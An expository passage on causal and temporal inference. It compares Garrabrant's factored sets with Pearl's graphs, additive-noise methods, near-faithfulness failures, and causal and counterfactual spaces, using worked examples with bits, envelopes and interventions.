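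This graph satisfies faithfulness for the three variables, even though Y is a deterministic function of the other two. The gain in the example therefore comes from thinking to test N, not from a new way of drawing conclusions from the test. Pearl's theory allows N to be added to the list of variables but gives no reason to add it. Garrabrant's framework does give a reason, because he holds that a variable is nothing more than the information it carries, which makes N as legitimate a variable as X and Y.

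The PC algorithm's conclusion that X causes Y assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the listed ones. Without that assumption, the collider shows only that Y does not cause X. Garrabrant's proof also covers models with hidden factors, but its conclusion that X is before Y is slightly weaker than the claim that X causes Y.

The methods differ further in Garrabrant's second example, which adds a third observed bit. Suppose a device at the receiving end writes a log entry Z. The device usually copies Y, but sometimes sticks at 0 or 1. Z then depends on X and on N, but is independent of each of them given Y. Garrabrant uses these facts, and the fact that Y does not fully determine Z, to prove that X is before Y and Y is before Z.

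The second half of this proof uses conditional histories. Given Y, X and N determine each other, so the history of X given Y contains all the factors of Y. Z is orthogonal to X given Y, so the history of Z given Y contains none of them. Those factors can therefore affect Z only by changing Y. Since Z depends on X, a change in Y can change Z, and Garrabrant shows that every factor of Y is therefore in the history of Z. Z also varies when Y is fixed, so its history contains at least one more factor.

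The PC algorithm fails here even with N on the list. It tests whether Y and Z are independent given X and N, and they are, because X and N determine Y. The algorithm therefore deletes the edge between Y and Z, which leaves Z connected to nothing, although Z depends on each of the other three variables. The same problem arose with the readings and their mean. Here X and N correspond to the readings, Y to the mean and Z to the clerk's report. A search that skipped tests in which the conditioning variables determine one of the pair would keep the edge and point it from Y to Z. A second advantage of factored sets, then, is that deterministic relationships don't cause wrong inferences, but this advantage appears only once a fourth variable is present.

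### Unequal error rates

The inference depends on the noisy line flipping zeros and ones at the same rate. In the earlier example, rain and wet pavement disagreed on 10 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones, so the method would put rain first. There is no reason to expect real rates to match. If a street cleaner's hose raises the dry-day figure to 20 per cent, disagreement depends on rain and also on whether the pavement is wet. No two of the three variables are then independent, so the method yields no inference.

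In general, suppose Y is 1 with probability a when X is 1, and with probability b when X is 0. Then X and Y disagree with probability 1 − a when X is 1, and with probability b when X is 0. X is independent of N only if these two probabilities are equal, that is, if a + b = 1. A graph with an arrow from X to Y puts no constraint on a and b, so (a, b) can be any point in the unit square. The points with a + b = 1 form a diagonal of the square, and a line has zero area.

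The factored set built from this graph gives the same result. N depends on all three of the set's factors, so X and N are not orthogonal, and they are independent only if the parameters happen to take particular values. In the two-factor model, whose factors are X and N, they are independent whatever their probabilities.

As with rain and the pavement, a model with the arrow reversed, in which Y is strictly before X, reproduces exactly the same probabilities. Garrabrant's method rejects this model only because the independence of X and N would be accidental in it. The inference therefore depends entirely on the counterpart of faithfulness, applied to N, which nobody measured separately.

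### Additive noise

The test is older than factored sets. The line-fitting method that one of Garrabrant's readers mentioned uses an additive-noise model, which assumes that the effect equals a function of the cause plus noise independent of the cause. A researcher fits the model in both directions and prefers the direction in which this independence holds. Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf extended the approach to discrete variables about a decade before Garrabrant's paper. For bits, addition that wraps around (1 + 1 = 0) is exclusive-or, so the model becomes Y = X xor N, and the test is whether X is independent of N.

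Lee and Spekkens (2015), in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, write the test as an equation in the observed probabilities. Let P(10) be the probability that X is 1 and Y is 0, and so on. There is one equation for each of the three possible independences:

| Structure | Independent pair | Equation | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X and N | P(00) · P(10) = P(11) · P(01) | 0.0189 | 0.0189 |
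| Y causes X | Y and N | P(00) · P(01) = P(11) · P(10) | 0.0441 | 0.0081 |
| X and Y are unconnected | X and Y | P(00) · P(11) = P(01) · P(10) | 0.1701 | 0.0021 |

The noisy line satisfies only the first equation. The joint distributions of two bits form a tetrahedron, and each equation defines a curved surface inside it.

The two approaches justify the same test differently. Additive-noise researchers assume in advance that the mechanism has a certain form, while Garrabrant assumes no form and takes any independence he finds as a sign of structure. His approach could go further for variables with more than two values, where addition is only one way to combine a cause with noise, because he considers every partition of the outcomes. But considering more candidates also makes it more likely that an independence will appear by coincidence.

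Lee and Spekkens also study mechanisms without additive noise. For example, if Y is X multiplied by a noise bit, then Y is 0 whenever X is 0, so we can't always recover the noise from X and Y to test it for independence. Lee and Spekkens instead write the observed probabilities as polynomials in the hidden ones, then eliminate the hidden ones algebraically to get conditions on the observed data. They allow any number of hidden variables and any functions, and show that hidden variables with two values are enough. They catalogue the distinguishable classes of mechanism for up to four such variables, and have evidence, but no proof, that the catalogue is complete.

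Even knowing all the possible functions is not always enough to infer the direction. The multiplied-noise mechanism can produce exactly the distributions in which Y is never 1 while X is 0. So can a mechanism that runs the other way, in which X is 1 if Y is 1 or a noise bit is 1.

In 2021 Garrabrant suggested a similar method as future research. A model with n binary factors has n free probabilities, while a distribution over k outcomes has k − 1. If k − 1 is larger than n, the model can produce only a lower-dimensional subset of the possible distributions, and the shape of that subset might reveal the order of the variables even when no two are independent. Lee and Spekkens had already done similar work for two bits. In 2024 Garrabrant and colleagues cited their work for using independence between functions of variables, but objected that it covers only two binary variables and offers no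 general model.

### Fair coins and medians

One reader objected that if X and Y are each 1 half the time, both are independent of N, however X and Y are related. For instance, let X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether they are older than the median. Half of all people are taller than the median and half are older, so there are as many tall young people as short old people. Whether X and Y differ, which is N, is therefore independent of each of them. Testing only X against N would put height before age, while testing only Y against N would put age before height.

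A researcher who runs both tests will at least notice the problem, because the method will give no answer rather than a wrong one. By the composition axiom, no factored set can make N orthogonal to both X and Y unless N is constant.

One fair input is enough to cause this, as with the two coins and their match. If X is fair, Y is independent of N no matter how often the line flips a bit. If N is fair instead, Y is independent of X. The 2024 paper illustrates this with two fair coins, one of which becomes slightly biased, but it names the wrong coin as losing its independence from the exclusive-or. The fair coin becomes dependent on the exclusive-or, while the biased coin stays independent of it.

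Garrabrant replied that the inference is meant for distributions in general position, whose probabilities satisfy no special equations beyond those the structure imposes. The reader then asked why the distributions the method requires should count as being in general position. A randomly chosen distribution over three bits has no independences. The method requires one bit to be the exclusive-or of the other two and two of the bits to be independent, but it fails if some probabilities also equal one half. The reader asked which real cases meet the first two conditions and avoid the third.

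N is the exclusive-or of X and Y by definition, so that condition doesn't constrain the data. The independence does, and fairness is a further constraint. In the tetrahedron of joint distributions, the first two surfaces in the table above meet only along a line, where X and Y are both fair. If the two-factor model's probabilities are chosen at random, the resulting distribution will not lie on that line.

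But researchers do not choose at random. They often make a numerical variable binary by splitting it at its median, which makes the two values equally likely and produces exactly the kind of distribution on which the method fails. The encrypted message was a similar case, because someone made the key bits fair on purpose.

Garrabrant hoped to use factored sets to infer which mathematical facts depend on which others. The probabilities would come from logical induction, a method he and others published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. He called the uniform distribution on four outcomes a major obstacle to this plan. He expected to often find pairs of unrelated statements that each look about 50 per cent likely, and factored sets can't represent all the independences that such a pair produces.

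### Models with hidden structure

Factoring only the set of observed outcomes would be too restrictive a way to infer order. The four outcomes of two bits have only four factorizations, and three of these each make a pair among X, Y and N independent. If no pair is independent in the data, only the factorization with a single factor remains, in which no variable is strictly before another. This would rule out the eight-element model of rain and wet pavement, which is a natural description of how the pavement gets wet.

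Garrabrant therefore infers what he calls a factored set model, which consists of a factored set S and a function from S to the observed outcomes. Different elements of S can produce the same outcome. In the log entry example, S has 12 elements, one for each combination of two values of X, two values of N and three conditions of the device (copying, stuck at 0 and stuck at 1). The observer sees only three bits, which have eight possible outcomes. If Y and the log entry are both 0, the device may be copying or stuck at 0.

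The data consist of two lists of orthogonalities between partitions of the outcomes, one of those a model must have and one of those it must lack. For the noisy line, the first list needs only the entry that X is orthogonal to N, and the second needs only the entry that N is orthogonal to itself, which means that N is not constant. X counts as before Y if it is before Y in every model that satisfies both lists. Adding entries can never cancel an order already inferred, because it only removes models. Garrabrant also suggested letting some elements of S correspond to no observed outcome, to represent filtered data.

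This inference is hard to turn into an algorithm because X must come before Y in every model that satisfies the lists. If one model satisfies them, infinitely many do, because one can always add factors that the observer never sees. A computer could search for a model in which X is not before Y, and finding one would show that the order does not follow. Failing to find one would not show that the order does follow, unless someone proved that models above a certain size need not be checked. Garrabrant had no such bound and did not know whether the problem is decidable, meaning that some program always answers it correctly. A computer could also search for proofs like the two above, but he could not say whether that would be efficient.

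Another difficulty is that the number of partitions grows very quickly with the number of variables. Two binary variables give 15 partitions, three give 4,140, and four give more than 10 billion. Testing every pair of partitions for independence is therefore possible only in tiny cases, and a practical method would need some way to choose which partitions to test.

Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2024 paper presents a discovery algorithm, software or a test on data. The 2021 paper supports the method with its two worked proofs. The 2024 paper is mainly about representing independences and does not return to inferring order from them.

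### Near misses

Near-coincidences like the one with the slightly biased coin would also occur in a test on real data, and here they can reverse the inferred order. Suppose that Y comes first and is 1 with probability 1/3, and that X is then 1 with probability 0.8 if Y is 1 and 0.05 if Y is 0. These numbers don't look contrived, but they imply that X is 1 with probability 0.3 and that X and Y disagree with probability 0.1, as on the noisy line. The disagreement rate is 11.1 per cent when X is 1 and 9.5 per cent when X is 0, so a test that failed to detect the difference could wrongly infer that X comes first.

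The correlation between X and N is only about 0.024, so a researcher would need about 6,800 observations for it to reach twice its standard error. The correlation between Y and N is 0.24, so about 70 would be enough. With a thousand observations, the researcher would usually accept that X is independent of N, see that Y is not, and conclude that X is before Y, when in fact Y is before X. Comparing the strengths of the two dependences would lead to the same mistake.

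Near misses like this are common in graphs with more variables. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) measured them in *Since Faithfulness Fails* using a stricter version of faithfulness, which requires every dependence that the graph implies to show up as a correlation above some threshold. They generated random nonlinear mechanisms on sparse graphs with six variables. Only about half of the resulting distributions met the requirement at a threshold of 0.03, and about 20 per cent met it at 0.1. The share fell as the graphs became larger or denser, in line with an earlier theorem about linear models.

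Olko and colleagues then tested how much this matters for discovery. They generated 90 data sets from graphs with five variables and compared every possible graph by brute force, using neural networks of the same design as the ones that had generated the data. A real study would have much worse conditions. The procedure recovered the correct class of graphs for 6 data sets with 80 observations each, 26 with 250, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. More than half therefore remained unsolved, and increasing the samples from 2,500 to 8,000 barely helped. The data sets that needed 8,000 observations all had very weak dependences. Four published neural methods also performed poorly, and Olko and colleagues concluded that the field needs a new approach instead of better versions of the current one.

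The result suggests a problem for factored sets too, although their experiments did not involve them. Each derived variable that a method considers adds more independences to test, and as the collection grows, the weakest real dependence in it can become weaker but not stronger. A framework that considers every partition needs faithfulness to hold for all of them.

Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, also start from the problem that no finite sample can distinguish an exact violation of faithfulness from a close one. In their main example, a hidden variable affects both a treatment and an outcome. If the treatment's effect nearly cancels the association that the hidden variable creates, treatment and outcome are almost uncorrelated in the data, and a researcher who assumes faithfulness will infer that the treatment does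 nothing.

Their alternative, naturalness, does not rely on exact independence. It assumes that a weak association in the data limits how strong the underlying causal effect can be. The limit varies by field, so they estimate it from past problems in which randomized trials revealed the true effects. For example, trials at some hospitals could indicate how far to trust the same kind of data from another hospital. Ordinary faithfulness is the special case in which no association means no effect. The approach needs either trials from similar problems or a strong prior opinion, and so far it addresses only the effect of one treatment on one outcome.

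Soares and colleagues also accept that some exact independences have a reason behind them. One variable plausibly has exactly no effect on another if no mechanism connects them, whereas nothing would keep two separate effects exactly balanced. The same distinction is useful for the two bits. If interference on a line does not depend on which bit is being sent, the two error rates are equal for a reason. Rain and a street cleaner's hose wet the pavement in different ways, so their error rates would match only by luck. The table of probabilities can be identical in the two cases, so a researcher has to know something about the mechanism before treating the independence as evidence of order.

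## Whether order in a factored set is causal order

In 2021 Garrabrant described his method as temporal inference and used "causal" for the work by Pearl that inspired it. In a factored set, X is before Y when Y depends on every factor that X depends on. Whether this makes X a possible cause of Y depends on what a variable is and what people want causal knowledge for.

### Variables as information

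A standard example in Pearl's work is that smoking leaves tar in the lungs and the tar causes cancer. If smoking acts only through tar, then smoking and cancer are independent given the amount of tar, and a search algorithm can use that fact. Garrabrant asked what would happen if researchers had instead recorded how much bad stuff is in the body and the ratio of tar to cancer. Together, these two quantities contain the same information as tar and cancer. But each mixes the original two, so knowing one would not normally make smoking independent of the other, and the algorithm would find no independence to use. Nothing in the data shows that tar is the better variable, so that knowledge came from the researchers when they chose what to record.

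Garrabrant's remedy is to consider every function of the recorded quantities. Tar is one of these functions, so the researchers find its independence whichever pair they chose. They no longer have to choose how to divide up the measurements, but they still have to choose what to measure, and the remedy doesn't help if their measurements don't determine the amount of tar.

The same reasoning applies to concepts. In the earlier example of grue and bleen, someone who records only a symbol's number and whether it is grue can work out its colour. Unless the probabilities are even, they can also infer that colour is the more primitive concept. Garrabrant told Filan that factored sets are in this sense also a theory of conceptual inference. Filan said that finding good concepts is related to finding the concepts a system uses, but is a different problem. Garrabrant replied that a neural network's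 individual neurons might be like grue, and be the wrong units for describing what the network computes.

If a variable is only the information it carries, two variables with the same information are the same partition, so they have the same history and can't differ in time. Garrabrant accepts this even when it conflicts with physical time. Filan raised Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box according to a forecast of whether Filan will take only that box or a second one as well. If the forecast is always right, Garrabrant treats the forecast and the choice as one variable at a single point in "logical time". That variable determines both what the box contains and what Filan takes. He said the problem seems circular only because logical time and physical time appear to run in different directions.

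### Alice, Bob and the envelopes

One reader of the 2021 talk compared factored sets with traditional causal models and judged that histories were the most natural way to recover "something like causal structure". Another reader doubted that the order was causal and gave an example with numbers in sealed envelopes. Consider three stories:

- Alice looks in three envelopes. Bob looks in ten, including Alice's three.
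- Alice looks in three envelopes and tells Bob what she saw. He then looks in seven more.
- Bob looks in ten envelopes and then tells Alice what was in three of them.

If each envelope is a factor, the history of Alice's knowledge contains three factors, and the history of Bob's contains those three and seven others. Alice's knowledge is therefore strictly before Bob's in every story, even the one in which she learned everything from him. The reader concluded that "before" means something more like "depends on fewer basic facts".

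A reply in the same discussion agreed, with reservations, that "causal" was not quite the right word. Garrabrant endorsed that view, at least provisionally, and thought it pointed to the largest disagreement between his theory of time and Pearl's. He had told Filan that a factored set drawn as a graph would be unconnected nodes, perhaps with arrows to whatever can be computed from them. In such a drawing, arrows run from the envelopes to Alice and to Bob, but not between Alice and Bob.

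The objection works because Alice and Bob copy the numbers perfectly. Suppose instead that each of them sometimes misreads or mishears a number, and add one factor for Alice's slips and one for Bob's. Their beliefs about the three shared envelopes then have these histories:

| Story | Alice's beliefs | Bob's beliefs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| both look | envelopes, Alice's slips | envelopes, Bob's slips | neither is before the other |
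| Alice tells Bob | envelopes, Alice's slips | envelopes, both people's slips | Alice strictly before Bob |
| Bob tells Alice | envelopes, both people's slips | envelopes, Bob's slips | Bob strictly before Alice |

The order now matches who told whom. An observer who knew the true numbers could also tell these three stories apart from data. If Alice and Bob each looked for themselves, their beliefs are independent given the true numbers. If Alice told Bob, his beliefs are independent of the true numbers given hers. If Bob told Alice, her beliefs are independent of the true numbers given his.

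This agrees with the earlier conversion of causal graphs, in which each node has factors of its own and a node's ancestors are exactly the nodes strictly before it. "Before" can therefore be read causally when every variable has some randomness that doesn't come from its causes. That reading fails for exact copies and other deterministic functions, the cases Garrabrant most wanted to include.

### Setting a variable by hand

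Pearl's theory treats exact copies differently because it covers experiments as well as observations. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged. This assumes that mechanisms can change one at a time. Garrabrant told Filan that inferring causal structure is appealing partly because it can help answer questions about interventions. He also accepted a reader's point that structural causal models contain structure he ignores.

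Suppose a sensor records whether a room is cold, a program copies the reading into a log, and a heater responds to the sensor. The reading and the log entry always agree, so in a factored set they are one variable, which comes before the heater's state. Yet editing the log won't affect the heater, while tampering with the sensor will. Pearl's graph represents the difference with an arrow from the sensor to the heater and none from the log.

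A factored set can represent it too, if S includes the possibility of editing. We can add a factor with three values: leave the log alone, write "cold", or write "warm". This factor is in the history of the log entry but not of the heater's state, so the log entry is no longer before the heater's state, though the sensor reading still is. In part of his work, Pearl similarly describes an intervention as an extra cause that is normally idle.

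This preserves the principle that variables with the same information can't differ in time, since the reading and the log entry no longer carry the same information. But the modeller has to choose which variables get an editing factor, which singles out certain variables much as Pearl's list does. Inferring the new order from data also requires records in which someone edited the log.

Factored sets do have one kind of intervention built in. Garrabrant told Filan that one can view a factored set as a theory of intervention because its elements are like lists of coordinates, and one can change a single coordinate without changing the others. If X and Y are orthogonal, changing the factors X depends on can't affect Y.

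In the coloured-symbol example, if both numbers and both colours are equally common, any two of number, colour and grueness are independent, so no statistical test can single out one pair as the factors. But repainting a symbol changes its colour and grueness without changing its number, while changing its number and preserving its grueness requires both rewriting and repainting it. Number and colour are the natural factors because people can change them separately, which is a fact about mechanisms that the probabilities don't show.

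### Counterfactability

Garrabrant discussed counterfactuals in a November 2022 post, *Counterfactability*, which he called more speculative than his main work on factored sets. He expected to regret some of its definitions. He suggests that asking what would happen if an event E occurred makes sense when E is specific enough. E is counterfactable relative to the features of the world one cares about if, given E, those features are orthogonal to every variable before the one that records whether E happens. This means that once E has happened, how it came about makes no further difference to those features.

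To find what would have happened under such an event E, we take the actual element of S and replace its coordinates for the factors in E's history with those of any element of E. We keep its other coordinates and evaluate the features of interest at the resulting element. Garrabrant proves that the answer doesn't depend on which element of E we choose.

In the earlier chain, rain wets the pavement and wet pavement makes people slip. Suppose E is "the pavement is wet". If we care only about slipping, E is counterfactable, because how the pavement got wet has no effect on who slips. If we also care whether it rained, E isn't counterfactable, because the pavement can be wet from rain or for some other reason, and "suppose the pavement had been wet" doesn't specify which.

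In such cases, Garrabrant proposes replacing E with a more specific event that is counterfactable and whose history contains no factors outside the history of E. He shows that two familiar kinds of counterfactual do this in different ways.

- An evidential counterfactual picks at random among the ways E could have come about, according to their probabilities given E. With the earlier figures, the chance of rain becomes 86 per cent, the same as on days when someone observes wet pavement.
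- A causal counterfactual changes how the pavement responds to the weather, so that it is wet with or without rain. The chance of rain stays at 40 per cent, as it would if someone had used a hose.

Both give the same chance of slipping, as Garrabrant's general result implies. He applies this result to the dispute between evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates about the world, and causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it brings about. The two theories agree whenever all of an agent's options are counterfactable relative to what the agent values.

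Garrabrant thinks both theories choose the wrong specific event in other cases. Suppose someone plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with a similar psychology. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The opponent shares only part of the reasoning behind that person's decision. According to Garrabrant, the right counterfactual depends on how much reasoning the two share, which one can learn only by examining how the person reaches the decision.

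Garrabrant's definition gives counterfactable events a counterfactual using only the factored set. For wet pavement and rain, however, the causal answer also requires Pearl's graph, and the evidential answer requires a probability distribution. The more specific event could also be "it rained and that wet the pavement", and the factored set gives no basis for choosing the hose over the rain. Pearl-style interventions therefore fit into the framework, but the factors alone aren't enough to derive them.

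One reader objected that, in practice, the causal history of almost any real event includes nearly everything that happened on Earth before it, so perhaps only an almost complete description of the world at some moment would be counterfactable. Someone replied in the discussion that histories are much smaller in a simplified model, or once one takes past events as given, and suggested treating counterfactability as a matter of degree.

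### A probability distribution for every intervention

Causal spaces, which Junhyung Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, treat interventions as basic. Like a factored set, a causal space starts from a product of sets, but its coordinates are quantities that someone could intervene on, and they can depend on one another. One probability distribution describes what happens when nobody intervenes. For every subset of the coordinates, a function called a kernel takes the values imposed on those coordinates and returns a probability distribution over the whole space.

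The kernels must satisfy two axioms. Setting no coordinates leaves the original distribution unchanged, and any coordinates that are set keep the values imposed on them. The equations of a structural causal model determine the effects of interventions, whereas the kernels of a causal space specify them directly.

Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, illustrate this with travel insurance. Insurance costs 30 Swiss francs, and an uninsured traveller who has an accident pays 1,000. Their model gives the figures below, with the second row calculated from their table of probabilities:

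| Travellers | No danger | Low danger | High danger | Pay 1,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all, with no intervention | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.6% |
| those who choose to go uninsured | 18% | 71% | 10% | 1.3% |
| all, if made to go uninsured | 30% | 60% | 10% | 1.5% |
| all, if made to buy insurance | 5% | 65% | 30% | 0% |

Travellers who have to go without insurance choose safe trips more often than those who decline it. The third row therefore can't be calculated by conditioning, and the original distribution would be compatible with many other kernels.

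A causal space can also represent exact copies, even if no copy ever differs from its original in the observed data. If the sensor reading and the log entry are separate coordinates that have agreed in every observation, the kernel for setting the log can still leave the heater unchanged. Likewise, a kernel for implanting a false belief in Alice would change Bob's beliefs only in the story where she talks to him.

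The modeller must specify one of these kernels for each subset of the coordinates, which means 2ⁿ kernels for n coordinates. The two axioms place few constraints on how the kernels for different subsets relate. In a structural causal model, all the kernels follow from n equations, under the assumption that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others. Causal spaces don't need that assumption, and they can describe quantities that influence each other, such as supply and demand, and processes in continuous time, both of which are difficult to represent with the usual graphs. Park and Zhou don't address how to estimate causal effects from samples, so their framework is not an alternative to Garrabrant's for inferring order from observations.

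Park and Zhou partly agree with Garrabrant about which variables are real. They define effects on events instead of variables, because the raw variables in some data, such as the pixels of an image, mean little individually. An event such as "there is a cat in this image" can be an effect without a second model in which it is a variable. In the simplest case, an intervention has an active effect on an event if it changes the event's probability. Any event can be an effect, just as any partition can have a history, but an intervention still has to set coordinates from a fixed list.

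*Counterfactual Spaces* also calls an effect dormant if setting some coordinates alone doesn't change an event's probability but can change it alongside other interventions. A simple example is two fair coins and whether they match. Setting only the first coin leaves the chance of a match at one half, but once someone has also set the second coin, the first determines whether they match. In the factored set, the first coin is strictly before the match. Both frameworks therefore represent the dependence of the match on the first coin, even though the two are uncorrelated.

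Pearl ranks causal questions on a ladder, with observations at the bottom, interventions above them and counterfactuals at the top. In *Counterfactual Spaces*, Junhyung Park, Fanny Yang and Thomas Icard depart from Pearl by arguing that counterfactuals don't need interventions. They represent two possible worlds as a product of two spaces, with a joint probability distribution that specifies how much the worlds have in common.

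Park and colleagues give the example of a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. One can ask whether the student would have passed if someone had forced them to attend, or if they had been seen attending. These questions can have different answers, because a student who attends by choice may also be more diligent in other ways. They claim that their framework covers both questions, and that it strictly generalizes structural causal models and potential outcomes theory.

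The joint distribution matters because structural causal models require the two worlds to share all their background variables. Suppose luck on exam day is good 30 per cent of the time, middling 40 per cent and bad 30 per cent. The student passes only with good luck if they skip the class, and with good or middling luck if they attend. They skipped it and failed, so their luck was middling or bad. If luck is the same in the other world, where they attend, their chance of passing there is 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If luck is drawn afresh, the chance is 70 per cent. Garrabrant's replacement of coordinates gives 57 per cent, because luck is not in the history of attendance and so keeps its actual value. To get 70 per cent, a modeller would have to add another factor for luck in the other world.
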